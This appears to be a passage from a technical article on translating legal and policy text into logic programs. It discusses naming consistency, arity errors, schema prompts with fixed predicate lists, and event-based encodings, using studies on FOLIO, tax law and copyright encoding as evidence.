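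The ranking is a problem for anyone formalizing legal text. Careful drafters avoid synonyms for defined terms, but they can hardly avoid indirect references like "such consent" and "that person", and statutes are full of them. GPT-4 also had the whole problem in its prompt, including the words each phrase referred to. When a model translates one rule at a time, those words may be in another passage, so it would have to guess what "such consent" means before choosing a name.

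GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 became steadily less accurate as the developers rewrote more sentences in each ProofWriter problem.

### From short problems to long documents

SoLT's scores don't transfer directly to a policy or a statute. Its rewriting deliberately varies every repeated expression it can, which few drafters do, so the benchmark probably overstates how much the wording of a real document varies. But most models that Horner and colleagues tested on the telecommunications code did change names between passages, so real legal text carries a higher risk of inconsistent names than the original datasets.

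The shortness of the problems has the opposite effect, because it limits how many names a concept can get. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) reports an average of 5.3 premises per problem in FOLIO's validation set. A concept that comes up three times will rarely get more than three names, whereas a long policy may mention consent in 40 places.

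The models in the main experiments also translated each problem whole, so they could see the names they had already used. One comparison in the paper used an existing method closer to rule-by-rule translation, Divide-and-Translate, which splits a problem into small units of meaning, translates them independently and puts the results back together. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were each tested on the rewritten problems from six tasks. Divide-and-Translate had a higher SDS than ordinary translation in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and lower accuracy in 14. GPT-4's average SDS rose from 0.41 to 0.52, even though the method ends with a check of the whole translation.

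### Newer models and ASP

All the models in SoLT are old by now. The most recent, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, and its SDS with Divide-and-Translate was still between 0.30 and 0.59.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions of US tax law. The models translated descriptions of tax cases into facts in Prolog, a logic programming language that also matches symbols exactly. A solver combined these facts with tax rules that people had encoded. For 172 cases that required no arithmetic, the team also had a language model paraphrase the description. Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, which stayed at 80% for Gemini 3 Pro and went from 80% to 79% for GPT-5.2. None of the twelve models moved by more than three percentage points.

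The task is a more likely explanation for this stability than improvement in newer models, because GPT-4o, from 2024, was just as stable, going from 76% to 77%. The human-coded rules already fix the names that the facts must use, so a model has little reason to invent its own. The paraphrases also reworded each case as a whole and didn't deliberately vary the wording of a repeated concept. The study didn't count names, so a model could still have made naming errors that were equally common before and after the paraphrasing.

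In *Autoformalisation Answer Set Programs for Scheduling Problems using Few-Shot Learning and Chain-of-Thought*, Heyninck, van Gool and colleagues had models write ASP programs for scheduling exams, courses, nurses and sports fixtures. The models wrote the constraints one at a time from a shared list of predicates. The researchers judged each constraint by hand, so that one bad rule wouldn't spoil the score of a whole program, and Llama-3-70B got most of them right. But scoring rules separately can't reveal mismatches between them.

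### Wrong arity and swapped arguments

Arity mismatches are easier to count than duplicate names, because Prover9 reports an error when a file uses one symbol with different numbers of arguments. Bansal and colleagues had models translate 204 FOLIO problems ten times each using LINC, a 2023 method that pairs a language model with Prover9. In their error analysis of Qwen2.5 7B, 341 of 2,040 translations failed to run. When the model also wrote out its reasoning before each formula, 366 failed. The two common causes were inconsistent arity, such as `Likes(x)` in one premise and `Likes(x,y)` in another, and malformed formulas. Writing out the reasoning led to more arity mismatches and fewer malformed formulas. Qwen2.5 7B is a small model, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

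Unfamiliar words seem to make arity errors more likely. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) found many arity errors on ProntoQA, which uses invented nouns such as "jumpus". Training small models on examples of correct translations reduced these errors, though less consistently than it reduced some other kinds of error.

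The same study had models with three to four billion parameters list their predicates before writing the formulas, then measured how closely the formulas followed the list. On FOLIO, 76% to 88% of the predicates in the formulas were on the list, depending on the model. Some of the others may be concepts the model left off its list rather than new names for listed ones, but they show that a model can depart from a list it has just written.

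Fewer studies have counted swapped symbols. In *∀uto∃val*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) had models describe a formula in English and then turn the description back into a formula without seeing the original. Models often swapped the predicate and its argument, so that `stew(Deane)` came back as `Deane(stew)`, and they often got the arity wrong. Karia and colleagues call the swap quite common but give no figure. Models were less accurate with English names than with arbitrary ones such as `pred3(p5)`. This surprised the researchers, but English names are easier to reword or leave out of a description, and the models often failed to mention them.

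*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists swapping two of a predicate's arguments as a translation error and credits the category to a 2008 analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students. It credits the category of wrong predicate names to both that analysis and a 2024 study of language models by Thatikonda's group. Both earlier studies looked at one statement at a time, so they could detect a wrong name but not two statements that used different names for the same concept.

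*A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) also counts wrong names by comparison with a reference translation. GPT-4o labeled the main fault in 771 well-formed but wrong outputs from T5-Base, an older and much smaller model. Predicate names were the main fault in about a third of them. The paper's example is `loud` in place of `loudly`, a change of word class like those in the SoLT pilot.

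### Several properties in one name

A model can also combine several properties into one predicate. In *Learning Semantic Structure through First-Order-Logic Translation*, Chaturvedi and Asher (2024) trained four models to translate simple sentences about pairs of objects, such as a red car in front of a blue house. For a big, red, shiny car, a model might write `BigRedShiny(x)` where the correct formula has `Big(x)`, `Red(x)` and `Shiny(x)`. The solver can't derive `Red(x)` from the combined name, so any rule about red things doesn't apply to this car.

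Chaturvedi and Asher scored each translation twice, first by exact match with the correct formula and then by whether a program could recover the right properties for each object. They treat the gap between the two scores as a sign of how often a model joined separate predicates into one. When each object had one property, Mistral-7B scored 48.0% on exact match and 85.7% on recovery, while Llama-3-8B scored 81.4% and 90.5%. The gap can also be small because a model makes other errors. With three properties per object, Llama-3-8B scored 28.6% and 29.1%, because most of its formulas were wrong in ways that splitting the joined names couldn't fix.

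The models sometimes combined properties into one predicate name for one sentence pattern but not for another, so the same property could be a separate predicate in one formula and part of a longer name in the next. Chaturvedi and Asher suspect that the models learned to combine properties from FOLIO, which was part of their training data and sometimes does the same.

Bansal and colleagues report that if one premise uses `Dog` and another uses `CuteDog`, Prover9 can't infer that a cute dog is a dog, so the pipeline outputs "Uncertain" for a question that the text answers. The problem persisted even though their prompt for the version with written reasoning warned against predicates with overlapping meanings. In 2023, the LINC paper had already described the wider problem of translations omitting such facts because the text leaves them implicit. Splitting names automatically may help, but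 *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) lists it as future work, with `ProtectFromRain` as its example.

Models can also put negation inside a name, as in `cannotResolveIn15Days(X)` from the telecommunications code. Thatikonda and colleagues print a formula in which athletes satisfy `¬NeverExercises(x)`, but they use it to illustrate a different fault, stray text after a formula. Their categories don't include negated names. A solver would allow the same person to satisfy both `NeverExercises` and `Exercises`.

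## Fixing the vocabulary before translation

The most direct way to keep a concept from getting several names is to choose its name before anyone translates a rule. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) tried this with human coders in *Encoding legislation*, the Copyright Act experiment that Horner and colleagues cite.

Three legally trained research assistants, all used to writing DDL, encoded parts of the Act over two weeks. In the first week they worked alone on the fair dealing exceptions, which allow people to use protected works for purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. In the second week they first met for two hours to draft a shared file of key terms, then worked alone on the sections that define copyright and infringement. During this work they could consult the file but not edit it.

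To measure agreement between two coders, the researchers divided the number of terms they shared by the average number each had used. They then cleaned up the names and measured again. Cleaning meant applying one style of capitalization, removing words such as "the", putting verbs in the present tense and repairing some rules that wouldn't run. The table gives averages over the three pairs of coders:

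| Agreement on | Week 1, no shared list | Week 2, shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.9% | 38.7% |

(Horner and colleagues' summary of the experiment swaps two of these results. Their range of 30% to 56% for coders with a shared list is actually the week 1 range after cleaning.)

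Cleaning alone raised the week 1 figure from 4% to 40%, so many of the differences were only in spelling and grammar, which a script could largely fix. The shared list seems to have helped more, but the coders encoded different sections each week, so some of the rise may be due to the change in text. Three coders are also too few for a precise estimate.

Agreement on rules stayed much lower. A single different name makes two otherwise identical rules differ, and the coders also arranged the same concepts in different ways. Section 31(1)(c) gives the copyright owner the right to rent out certain works reproduced in a sound recording, but not computer programs. One coder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs and a superiority pair. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound.

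A company building one rule set needs its coders' rules to connect, even if the coders write them differently. The blog post *ICAIL 2021*, by a practitioner who encodes law, makes a related criticism, that the similarity scores don't distinguish code that is only written differently from code that also behaves differently. In the rental example, though, the coders also gave the conclusion different names, even after their meeting. One name ends in `workReproducedInSoundRecording` and the other in `inSoundRecording`. If both coders' rules were in one file, the second coder's exception wouldn't affect the first coder's rule. That happens to be harmless here, because the first rule already leaves out computer programs.

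A follow-up experiment tested naming patterns instead of a shared list. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes five patterns for turning a clause into a term. The subject-predicate-object pattern, for example, turns "copyright subsists in the work" into `Copyright_Subsist_Work`. Two groups of four law students in Dhaka learned the patterns and encoded nearly the same sections as the original coders. The groups worked unmonitored on the fair dealing exceptions and one other section, where they agreed on 47% of terms and 18% of rules as written, compared with 4% and 0% in the original experiment. Researchers monitored them on the remaining sections, where they agreed on 89% of terms and 87% of rules.

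The comparison is hard to interpret because members of a group could agree on names with each other, and the monitoring may have led both groups to the same answers. A pattern can also produce more than one name for the same sentence. "The first publication of the work took place in Australia" can become `First_Publication_TookPlace_Australia` or `Work_First_Published_Australia`, depending on what the coder takes as the subject.

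### Building the list

For a policy like the hospital's, someone could build the vocabulary in six steps.

1. **Collect the terms.** Read the whole policy, starting with any definitions, and list every expression for a person, thing, condition or act that affects the outcome of a rule. Sections on forms and procedures matter too, because they often use different words for the same things.

2. **Group synonyms and opposites.** "Withdraws" and "revokes" probably belong together. Cristani and colleagues recommend a glossary with a thesaurus that gives a standard term for each set of synonyms and antonyms. The grouping requires knowledge of the policy. If "disclose" covers outsiders and "share" covers colleagues, they need separate terms. Opposites need care as well. Since `not consented(R)` covers both refusal and silence, a policy that treats them differently needs a separate predicate for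 refusal.

3. **Decide how finely to divide concepts.** Before they had a shared list, one copyright coder used the single term `purposeOf.researchOrStudy` where another used eight, including `work.producedBy.personLecturing.inCourseOfStudy`. Witt and colleagues prefer to start with fine divisions and group them later. The practitioner behind *ICAIL 2021* thinks no single level suits every project. "Car in a park" can be one concept or two, depending on the questions people will ask and the facts they can supply.

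4. **Fix each name, arity and argument role.** The list should specify that in `patient_of(P,R)`, P is the patient and R is the record.

5. **Write a definition.** It should mention close cases that the predicate doesn't cover, such as consent to treatment in the definition of `consented(R)`.

6. **Record where each predicate comes from.** Mark each one as a case fact or as the conclusion of a rule, since the solver can't determine which it is.

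Published papers give conflicting advice on the third step. Cristani and colleagues told their coders to join an adjective to its noun, so that "divorced spouse" becomes `divorced_spouse`. Horner and colleagues told their models to split such phrases, writing `complaint(X), urgent(X)` instead of `urgentComplaint(X)`. Either convention can work if the whole rule set follows it.

Some languages enforce part of this procedure. Turnip, the implementation of DDL that Witt and colleagues used, requires coders to declare every term before using it and lets them attach a description. This catches misspelled names, but a coder can still declare two names for one concept. ASP has no such requirement, so the prompt has to give the model the list.

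### A schema prompt for the hospital policy

Schema prompting means giving the model the list of permitted predicates along with each passage. For the hospital policy, the prompt could look like this:

```
Translate the passage into ASP rules for clingo. Use only the
predicates and acts listed here, with the arguments shown.

PREDICATES
record(R)             R is a patient record. [case fact]
patient_of(P,R)       P is the patient described in record R.
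                      [case fact]
consented(R)          The patient has agreed to disclosure of R
                      outside the hospital. Not consent to treatment.
                      Other wording: agrees, authorizes. [case fact]
revocation_form(P,R)  Patient P has signed a form revoking consent
                      to disclosure of R. [case fact]
withdrawn(R)          Consent to disclosure of R has ended.
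                      Other wording: revoked, cancelled. [rule]
permitted(A)          The policy permits act A.
                      Other wording: may, is allowed to. [rule]
forbidden(A)          The policy forbids act A.
                      Other wording: must not, may not. [rule]

ACTS (use only inside permitted or forbidden)
disclose(R)           Giving R to anyone outside the hospital.
                      Other wording: share, release, pass on.

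If the passage needs a concept that is not listed, the model should write MISSING instead of inventing a predicate or using the nearest one. It should then quote the words that express the concept, propose a predicate with its argument roles, name the closest listed predicate, and explain how that predicate differs from the proposed one.

PASSAGE
Staff are allowed to share a record if the patient agrees, unless
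the patient has since revoked that agreement.
```

A correct translation is:

```
permitted(disclose(R)) :- record(R), consented(R), not withdrawn(R).
```

The list gives a fixed name for each of "allowed", "share" and "revoked", the words in the passage that led to disconnected rules in the earlier examples. The same list accompanies the section on paperwork, so its rule should conclude `withdrawn(R)`, not `consent_revoked(P,R)`. The model that extracts the facts of a case needs the list too.

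Even with the list, the model sometimes needs the neighbouring text, for example to tell whether "Where such consent has lapsed" refers to consent to disclosure or consent to treatment. Models also don't always follow a list, as Thatikonda and colleagues found with small models, so a script should check every name and arity in the output against the list and send back any formula that doesn't match.

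### Where the list can come from

An expert glossary is the best source for distinctions that depend on how the organization interprets its own policy, such as whether agreement by telephone counts as consent. But it is slow to produce. The copyright coders spent two hours on the key terms for three sections of the Act.

A legal ontology, a published catalogue of legal concepts and the relations between them, saves some of this work. Existing standards can also help. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* takes its definitions of obligation, prohibition and permission from LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules. Such sources are most useful for concepts that many laws share, and are unlikely to define what a particular hospital counts as a therapy note.

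If the rules govern an AI agent, the agent's tools and databases already have names. Suppose a hospital's assistant releases records by calling `release_record(record_id, recipient_id)`. The software fixes the number and order of the arguments, and the assistant's requests arrive in that form. Using the tool's names in the rules avoids translating those requests into a separate vocabulary. But a tool schema describes what the software can do, so it may have no name for "medical emergency" or "valid consent". It may also have several names for what the policy treats as one act, if the assistant can email a record, export it or read it aloud.

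A model can draft a list of terms from the policy before it writes any rules. This is the option that takes the least effort, but it can still produce inconsistent names if the model extracts terms from each passage separately. Horner and colleagues' two-stage pipeline worked on separate passages and did worse than their best single-step prompt. It makes more sense to extract terms from the whole document at once, if it fits in the prompt, and to have someone who knows the policy edit the list.

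A reasonable plan for the hospital's assistant is to first take the terms for acts and case facts from the tool schema, then let a model propose the rest and ask an expert to settle the doubtful ones.

### Tests of supplied predicates

*Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* provides the clearest test of supplying a model with a list of predicates. Its dataset pairs about 50,000 English sentences with formulas that contain 62,981 distinct predicates. Because there are more predicates than sentences, a model is unlikely to guess which name the reference formula uses.

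The researchers fine-tuned six models, training them further on examples of the task. In one version, each sentence came with an alphabetical list of the predicates in its reference formula. In another, the list also included distractors, predicates taken from five other formulas. In a third, a model first predicted the list from the sentence. The table gives the percentage of formulas from their best model, Flan-T5-XXL, that were logically equivalent to the reference. For the last column, a program first matched predicates with similar spellings.

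| Input | As written | After matching similar names |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 38.8% | 54.8% |
| Sentence and exact list | 70.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Sentence, exact list and distractors | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Sentence and predicted list | 28.3% | 39.0% |

The list raised accuracy by about 30 points, and adding distractors reduced that gain by only about one point. All six models gained at least 18 points from the list with distractors. Without a list, matching similar spellings recovered 16 points, so at least half of the benefit seems to come from the names themselves. Some of the rest may also come from the names, since a spelling comparison would miss pairs such as "revoked" and "withdrawn". But an exact list also contains hints about the answer. For example, listing both `Red` and `Round` shows the model that it should keep the two properties separate.

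A predicted list of names made the results worse than no list. The model had to write formulas from names that might be wrong, and each prediction covered only one sentence, so the predictions couldn't make names consistent across sentences. This result is a reason to review an extracted list before using it, though it isn't direct evidence about lists extracted from a whole document.

The study has other limits as a guide to schema prompting. The lists contained names but no arities or definitions, and the models had been specially trained to use them. GPT-4o reached 18.2% with worked examples in its prompt, but this comparison doesn't show how much a list would have helped it.

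Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested general-purpose models, without further training, on 100 invented cases that ask how much tax a person owes under nine lightly edited sections of US tax law. In one set of runs, the model read the statutes in English and wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts. In the other, it received a human-written Prolog translation of the statutes, along with the five most similar cases and their correct translations, and wrote only the facts. The researchers counted a case as unanswered if the program failed or took more than ten seconds.

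| Model | Model writes rules and facts: right / wrong / unanswered | Statutes supplied: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| GPT-5 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

The improvement doesn't show how much a fixed vocabulary helps. With the statutes supplied, the models also no longer had to interpret tax law or write rules for it, and they had five worked cases to imitate. When they wrote everything themselves, they produced rules and facts in one program, so they could keep names consistent without a fixed vocabulary.

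The worked cases probably gave the model some of the information that a schema prompt would. Jurayj and colleagues point out that the human translators chose one of several reasonable ways to represent each kind of fact, and that the examples and the statutes follow the same choices. The dataset uses 61 event-based predicates, a form the next section explains. A model that had never seen these predicates could describe a case accurately in other terms and still get the wrong tax.

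Some models didn't follow the examples well. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long reasoning, gained only two correct answers. A smaller reasoning model based on Llama 3.3 went from 2 right, 1 wrong and 97 unanswered to 29 right, 57 wrong and 14 unanswered. Supplying working rules makes the program more likely to run, even if the facts don't fit the rules. That may explain some of the new wrong answers, though the researchers didn't sort these errors by cause.

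### Policy systems that define their predicates first

Some recent systems for checking behavior against a policy define their predicates before they examine any case. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks a chatbot's answers against a safety policy. They wrote the policy's predicates and rules in advance with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand. Each predicate has a name and a short description. For every request and answer, a language model estimates the probability that each predicate is true. ProbLog, a version of Prolog that handles probabilities, then applies the rules.

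The model that judges a conversation only chooses between "True" and "False". It never writes a predicate name, so it can't introduce a synonym, a wrong arity or swapped arguments. This is a stronger safeguard than a list in a prompt, but it only works when the system can ask about every predicate in advance. The predicates take no arguments because they all describe the same conversation. The hospital policy would need a separate question for every relevant combination of patient, record and guardian.

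Chatterji and colleagues compared policies with 4, 8, 16 and 24 predicates on 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Harmful answers to unsafe requests fell from 2.0% (four requests) with 4 predicates to 0.5% (one request) with 16, and unnecessary refusals of safe requests fell from 16.4% to 14.4%. These differences are small, and using 24 predicates changed neither figure further. The comparison is about how finely to divide a policy, and the experiments don't measure naming consistency.

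*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating policy. A model turns each guideline into a logical formula that describes a violation. The system then writes a true-or-false question for each atom in the formula, and a model answers the questions from the contract. On 475 decisions about five contracts, the system scored 73.7 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. The best prompting method without formal rules scored 42.9.

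The paper describes the formulas as using a shared vocabulary of standard predicates, but the model translates each guideline separately, and each translation has its own list of predicates and constants. The main results concern compliance decisions, so they don't show how consistently the guidelines use the same names.

Inconsistent names would do less harm here than in the hospital policy, because each formula reports its own violation without depending on another formula's conclusion. If two guidelines used different names for the same fact, the system would ask about it twice and might get two different answers. Malik and colleagues test each guideline separately, using a passage that violates it, so their tests wouldn't reveal such a difference.

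### When a concept is missing from the list

The main objection to a fixed vocabulary is that nobody can foresee every concept a long policy will need. If the prompt allows only listed predicates, the model may use the closest one even when it doesn't fit.

Suppose a later passage in the hospital policy lets researchers read a patient's record if the patient has agreed to join their study. The list has only one predicate for consent, so the model uses `consented(R)`. When a patient joins a study, the model that extracts the facts records `consented(rec1)`. The solver then derives `permitted(disclose(rec1))`, and the hospital may release the record to the patient's employer.

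This is the reverse of a vocabulary mismatch. Two concepts now share one name, so rules that should be separate affect each other. The list of predicates also contains no suspicious pair of names, so a reviewer has to compare the rule with the original passage to find the error.

The tests above don't show how often this happens, because both used a complete list of predicates. In the fine-tuning study, the lists always included every predicate the sentence needed, sometimes along with distractors. In the tax study, people had already represented every case with the same predicates as the statutes.

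Chatterji and colleagues blame one failure partly on missing predicates. A user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The model gave the request only a 6% probability of being harmful, and the system let the chatbot's answer stand. They suggest adding predicates for records about third parties and for whether the user has authorization. They also note that the answer, which directed the user to the proper government office, was arguably safe.

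The remedy is to let the list grow, with a person approving each addition. In the hospital prompt, the `MISSING` instruction lets the model report words that no listed predicate fits, instead of choosing a poor match. The person responsible for the list then decides whether those words express a listed concept, a new concept or something the rules don't need to cover. The research passage would need a new predicate such as `study_consent(P,S,R)`, meaning that patient P has agreed to let the researchers in study S read record R. Permission to disclose would also need to identify the recipient, so the act would become `disclose(R,T)`, where T is the person or group receiving the record.

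Changes like these affect passages the model has already translated. Every rule that uses `disclose(R)` needs the extra argument, and someone should reread the passages translated with `consented(R)` in case any of them also concerned research. Recording which numbered version of the list each translation used shows which rules to check. Cristani and colleagues recommend repeating the whole cycle of glossary, guidelines and coding until errors fall to an acceptable level.

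The copyright coders had no such procedure. They could create new terms in week 2 but couldn't add them to the shared file, so the other coders didn't see them. That may explain some of the disagreement that remained after cleaning, though Witt and colleagues don't report how many of the unmatched terms were new.

Parallel translation creates the same risk. If two passages about coroners go to the model in separate calls, it may propose `coroner_request(R)` for one and `inquest_demand(C,R)` for the other. Approving each proposal as it arrives would put both on the list, so the person in charge should collect the proposals and compare them before adding any.

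## Choosing predicate forms that keep arity and argument order stable

Even when everyone uses the same name for a concept, they may disagree about how many arguments it takes and in what order. Suppose the hospital's list contains the name `disclosed` but says nothing about its arguments. A model has to translate "Kim disclosed the record to Dr. Lee on Monday", where Kim is a nurse. Each of these is a reasonable answer:

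```
disclosed(kim,rec1).
disclosed(kim,rec1,lee).
disclosed(kim,rec1,lee,monday).
```

A model is likely to give a predicate an argument for each thing the sentence mentions. A passage about staff duties may mention only the nurse and the record, while one about deadlines adds the day. The resulting predicates have two and three arguments, so clingo treats them as unrelated. Argument order can vary too, since "the record was disclosed by Kim" puts the record first.

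Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three correct translations of "Every student passed some exam". One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another uses the single property `PassedSomeExam(x)`, and the third adds grades. The researchers see no principled reason to prefer one without knowing what else the text contains. For example, `PassedSomeExam(x)` doesn't record which exam a student passed, so it is inadequate if another sentence depends on that. A model given one passage at a time lacks this context, so someone who knows the whole policy should choose the form in advance.

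### Fixed signatures

The simplest choice is to give each predicate a fixed signature, which specifies what goes in each argument position. A typed signature also specifies what kind of thing each argument must be:

```
disclosed(S,R,D,T)   staff member S disclosed record R
                     to person D on day T
```

Arity and argument order can't vary if every translation follows the signature, as with the schema prompt in the previous section. Small models may also need a check. Thatikonda and colleagues had one model list its predicates and a second model correct any arity errors before the first wrote its formulas. In one example, the list contained `HaveLongVacation` both with no arguments and with one. The check improved results overall, but arity errors remained a problem on ProntoQA. A script can find conflicting arities more reliably than a model, though it can't determine which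 arity is right.

Sentences that leave out a participant are harder to handle. In a rule's conditions, an underscore can stand for any value, as in `disclosed(S,R,_,_)`, but a fact needs an actual constant, such as `unknown`. The solver treats every `unknown` as the same thing, so a rule that looks for two records disclosed to the same person would match any two disclosures with unknown recipients. *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling* (2018) mentions using a separate predicate for each arity, such as `eat_intransitive` for "the cat eats", but this gives one concept two names.

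Types help with some swapped arguments. clingo doesn't check them itself, but a rule can:

```
type_error(withdrawn) :- withdrawn(P,R), not patient(P).
```

This rule would flag `withdrawn(rec1,ana)`, the swap that earlier left a permission in place after Ana revoked her consent. It wouldn't help with `guardian(leo,ana)`, because both arguments are people. The only protection there is the written description, "G is the guardian of P".

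Large rule sets don't always have such descriptions. DAPRECO formalizes most of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in more than 900 formulas. When Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) converted it to another logic in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, they had to work out what its predicates meant from how the formulas used them. For example, `GiveConsent(ehc,w,c)` seemed to mean that person w gives consent c, with `ehc` identifying the act of consenting. It had no position for the controller, the organization responsible for the data. Their replacement, `GiveConsent(ehc,w,x,epu)`, means that w allows x to use her data for purpose `epu`. But in their corrected formula, x is the processor, a company that handles the data for the controller. This looks like a slip, and it shows that a clear description doesn't guarantee that the right variable goes in each position.

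### Treating acts as objects

Event-based encoding avoids long argument lists by giving the act its own constant. Each participant then has a separate two-place predicate:

```
disclosure(e1).
agent(e1,kim).  object(e1,rec1).
recipient(e1,lee).  day(e1,monday).
```

If a sentence doesn't mention the recipient, the translation omits the `recipient` fact. The other facts keep the same form, so a rule about disclosures of records still applies. *Cross-lingual Semantic Parsing* (2018) describes the same advantage for systems that analyze sentences, which can add arguments one at a time before determining how many a predicate takes.

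The tax dataset that Jurayj and colleagues used has this form. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) encodes the marriage of Alice and Bob as an event with a start date and two agents, in no particular order. With an ordinary predicate, one rule might test for `married(alice,bob)` when the facts contain `married(bob,alice)`.

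In the hospital policy, event-based facts would also fix the arity mismatch between `withdrawn(R)` and `withdrawn(P,R)`:

```
withdrawal(e2).  agent(e2,ana).  object(e2,rec1).
withdrawn(R) :- withdrawal(E), object(E,R).
permitted(disclose(R)) :- record(R), consented(R), not withdrawn(R).
```

The second line is a helper rule that works whether or not the facts identify the patient. It is there because the exception has to test that no withdrawal event concerns R. That test involves two predicates, and a helper rule is the usual way to put them under a single `not`. The exception therefore still depends on an ordinary predicate, `withdrawn(R)`, with a fixed name and arity.

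Holzenberger and colleagues also combine the two forms. They encode the facts of each case as events, but their rules take ordered arguments. For example, `s7703_b_3(alice,home,2018)` checks whether section 7703(b)(3) applies to Alice maintaining her home in 2018. Naming predicates after section numbers leaves little room for synonyms, but the arguments still need a fixed order.

Some legal encodings treat acts as objects without giving each participant a separate predicate. DAPRECO uses reified input/output logic, in which an act or state becomes an object that other predicates can refer to. Robaldo and Adebayo (2021), in *Compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL*, write `PersonalDataProcessing'(e,x,z)` for the act e of x processing data z. The participants stay in ordered positions, so a model could still swap them or leave one out. Making the act an object lets rules refer to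 it. In their example, processing e is lawful if the person consented, unless `exceptionAgeDS(e)` holds, and a second rule derives that exception when the person is too young to consent.

As written, `withdrawn(R)` blocks disclosure forever, even if Ana later signs a new consent form. The hospital could also represent each consent as an event, so that a withdrawal can refer to the particular consent it cancels. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one object represents Alice giving Bob a book and another represents the fact that she did so voluntarily.

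Event encoding doesn't remove naming problems, because the roles need names too. A model might write `recipient(e1,lee)` in one place and `given_to(e1,lee)` in another. The list of role names can be short, though, because the same few roles serve many kinds of act. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) first had models analyze each sentence's grammar to find who did what to whom. Even so, one of their printed examples uses `At` for the park where two people are, but `Patient`, the role for the thing acted on, for the park bench they sit on. A rule that uses `At` to infer where people are would apply to the park but not to the bench.

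### What event encoding costs

Rules become longer and need more variables. Suppose that disclosing a sealed record to someone outside the hospital is a breach. With a fixed signature, the rule needs three conditions:

```
breach(R) :- disclosed(S,R,D,T), sealed(R), outside(D).
```

The event version needs five:

```
breach(R) :- disclosure(E), object(E,R), sealed(R),
             recipient(E,D), outside(D).
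```

If a model mistakenly writes `recipient(F,D)`, the rule no longer requires the outsider to have received the sealed record. An internal disclosure of that record would then count as a breach if any act had an outside recipient. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) groups such errors with swapped arguments in one item of its checklist for judging translations, so event encoding may partly replace one kind of error with another.

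Real rules can get much longer. Robaldo and Adebayo need nine conditions and six variables to express that processing is lawful if the person has consented, subject to the age exception. To save variables, they turn a predicate into an object only when another predicate has to refer to it. That keeps rules shorter, but when a model translates passages separately, one translation might use `DataSubject(w)` and another `DataSubject'(e,w)`, which differ in both name and arity.

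The extra complexity also makes rules harder to review. Legal experts had validated DAPRECO's version of the GDPR article on proving consent, but Hublet and colleagues found that the duty to prove consent applied in that version only if consent and processing happened at the same time. They blame the undocumented predicates and a representation of time that was too complicated even for experts. Their corrected formula still declares two variables that it never uses.

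Someone also has to decide when two descriptions concern the same event. One report might state that Kim disclosed the record on Monday, and another that Dr. Lee received it from Kim. If a model calls these `e1` and `e2`, a rule that needs both the recipient and the day won't apply, and a rule that counts disclosures will count two. A model that starts afresh with each report can just as easily make the opposite error, calling the first event `e1` every time, so that the solver combines unrelated disclosures into one. Using entry numbers from the hospital's disclosure log would avoid both errors if each disclosure has one entry.

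Finally, the rule set needs a policy on missing information. Holzenberger and colleagues treat an event with no end date as ongoing, which makes sense for a marriage. But a disclosure with no recorded recipient still had a recipient, and if the model omitted it, the breach rule above would never apply. A fixed signature at least requires the model to put something in that position.

### One-place predicates

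If every predicate takes exactly one argument, a model cannot put arguments in the wrong order. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*. They keep the main participant as the argument and put the others in the predicate's name, so "the cat chases the mouse" becomes `Chase_mouse(cat)`. They say this reduces errors in argument order and formatting, but makes names longer and the language less expressive.

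The sentence about Kim would become something like:

```
disclosed_rec1_to_lee_on_monday(kim).
```

No general rule about disclosures can use this fact, because the record and the doctor are now part of a string. Similarly, `has_guardian_ana(leo)` makes it hard to swap the guardian and the patient by mistake, but a rule that any guardian may consent for a patient would need a separate version for each guardian.

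The one-argument form also turns arity mismatches into name mismatches, such as the one between `withdrawn(rec1)` and `withdrawn_by_ana(rec1)`. The model must also choose the main participant, and in another passage it might choose the record and write `disclosed_by_kim_to_lee(rec1)`.

Models don't always follow a restriction on arity. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the prompt allowed only one object per predicate, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote `Eats(bear, tiger)` and many other two-place predicates. These formulas would have led to the right answer, but the system apparently rejected them and fell back on the model's reasoning in English, which gave the wrong answer.

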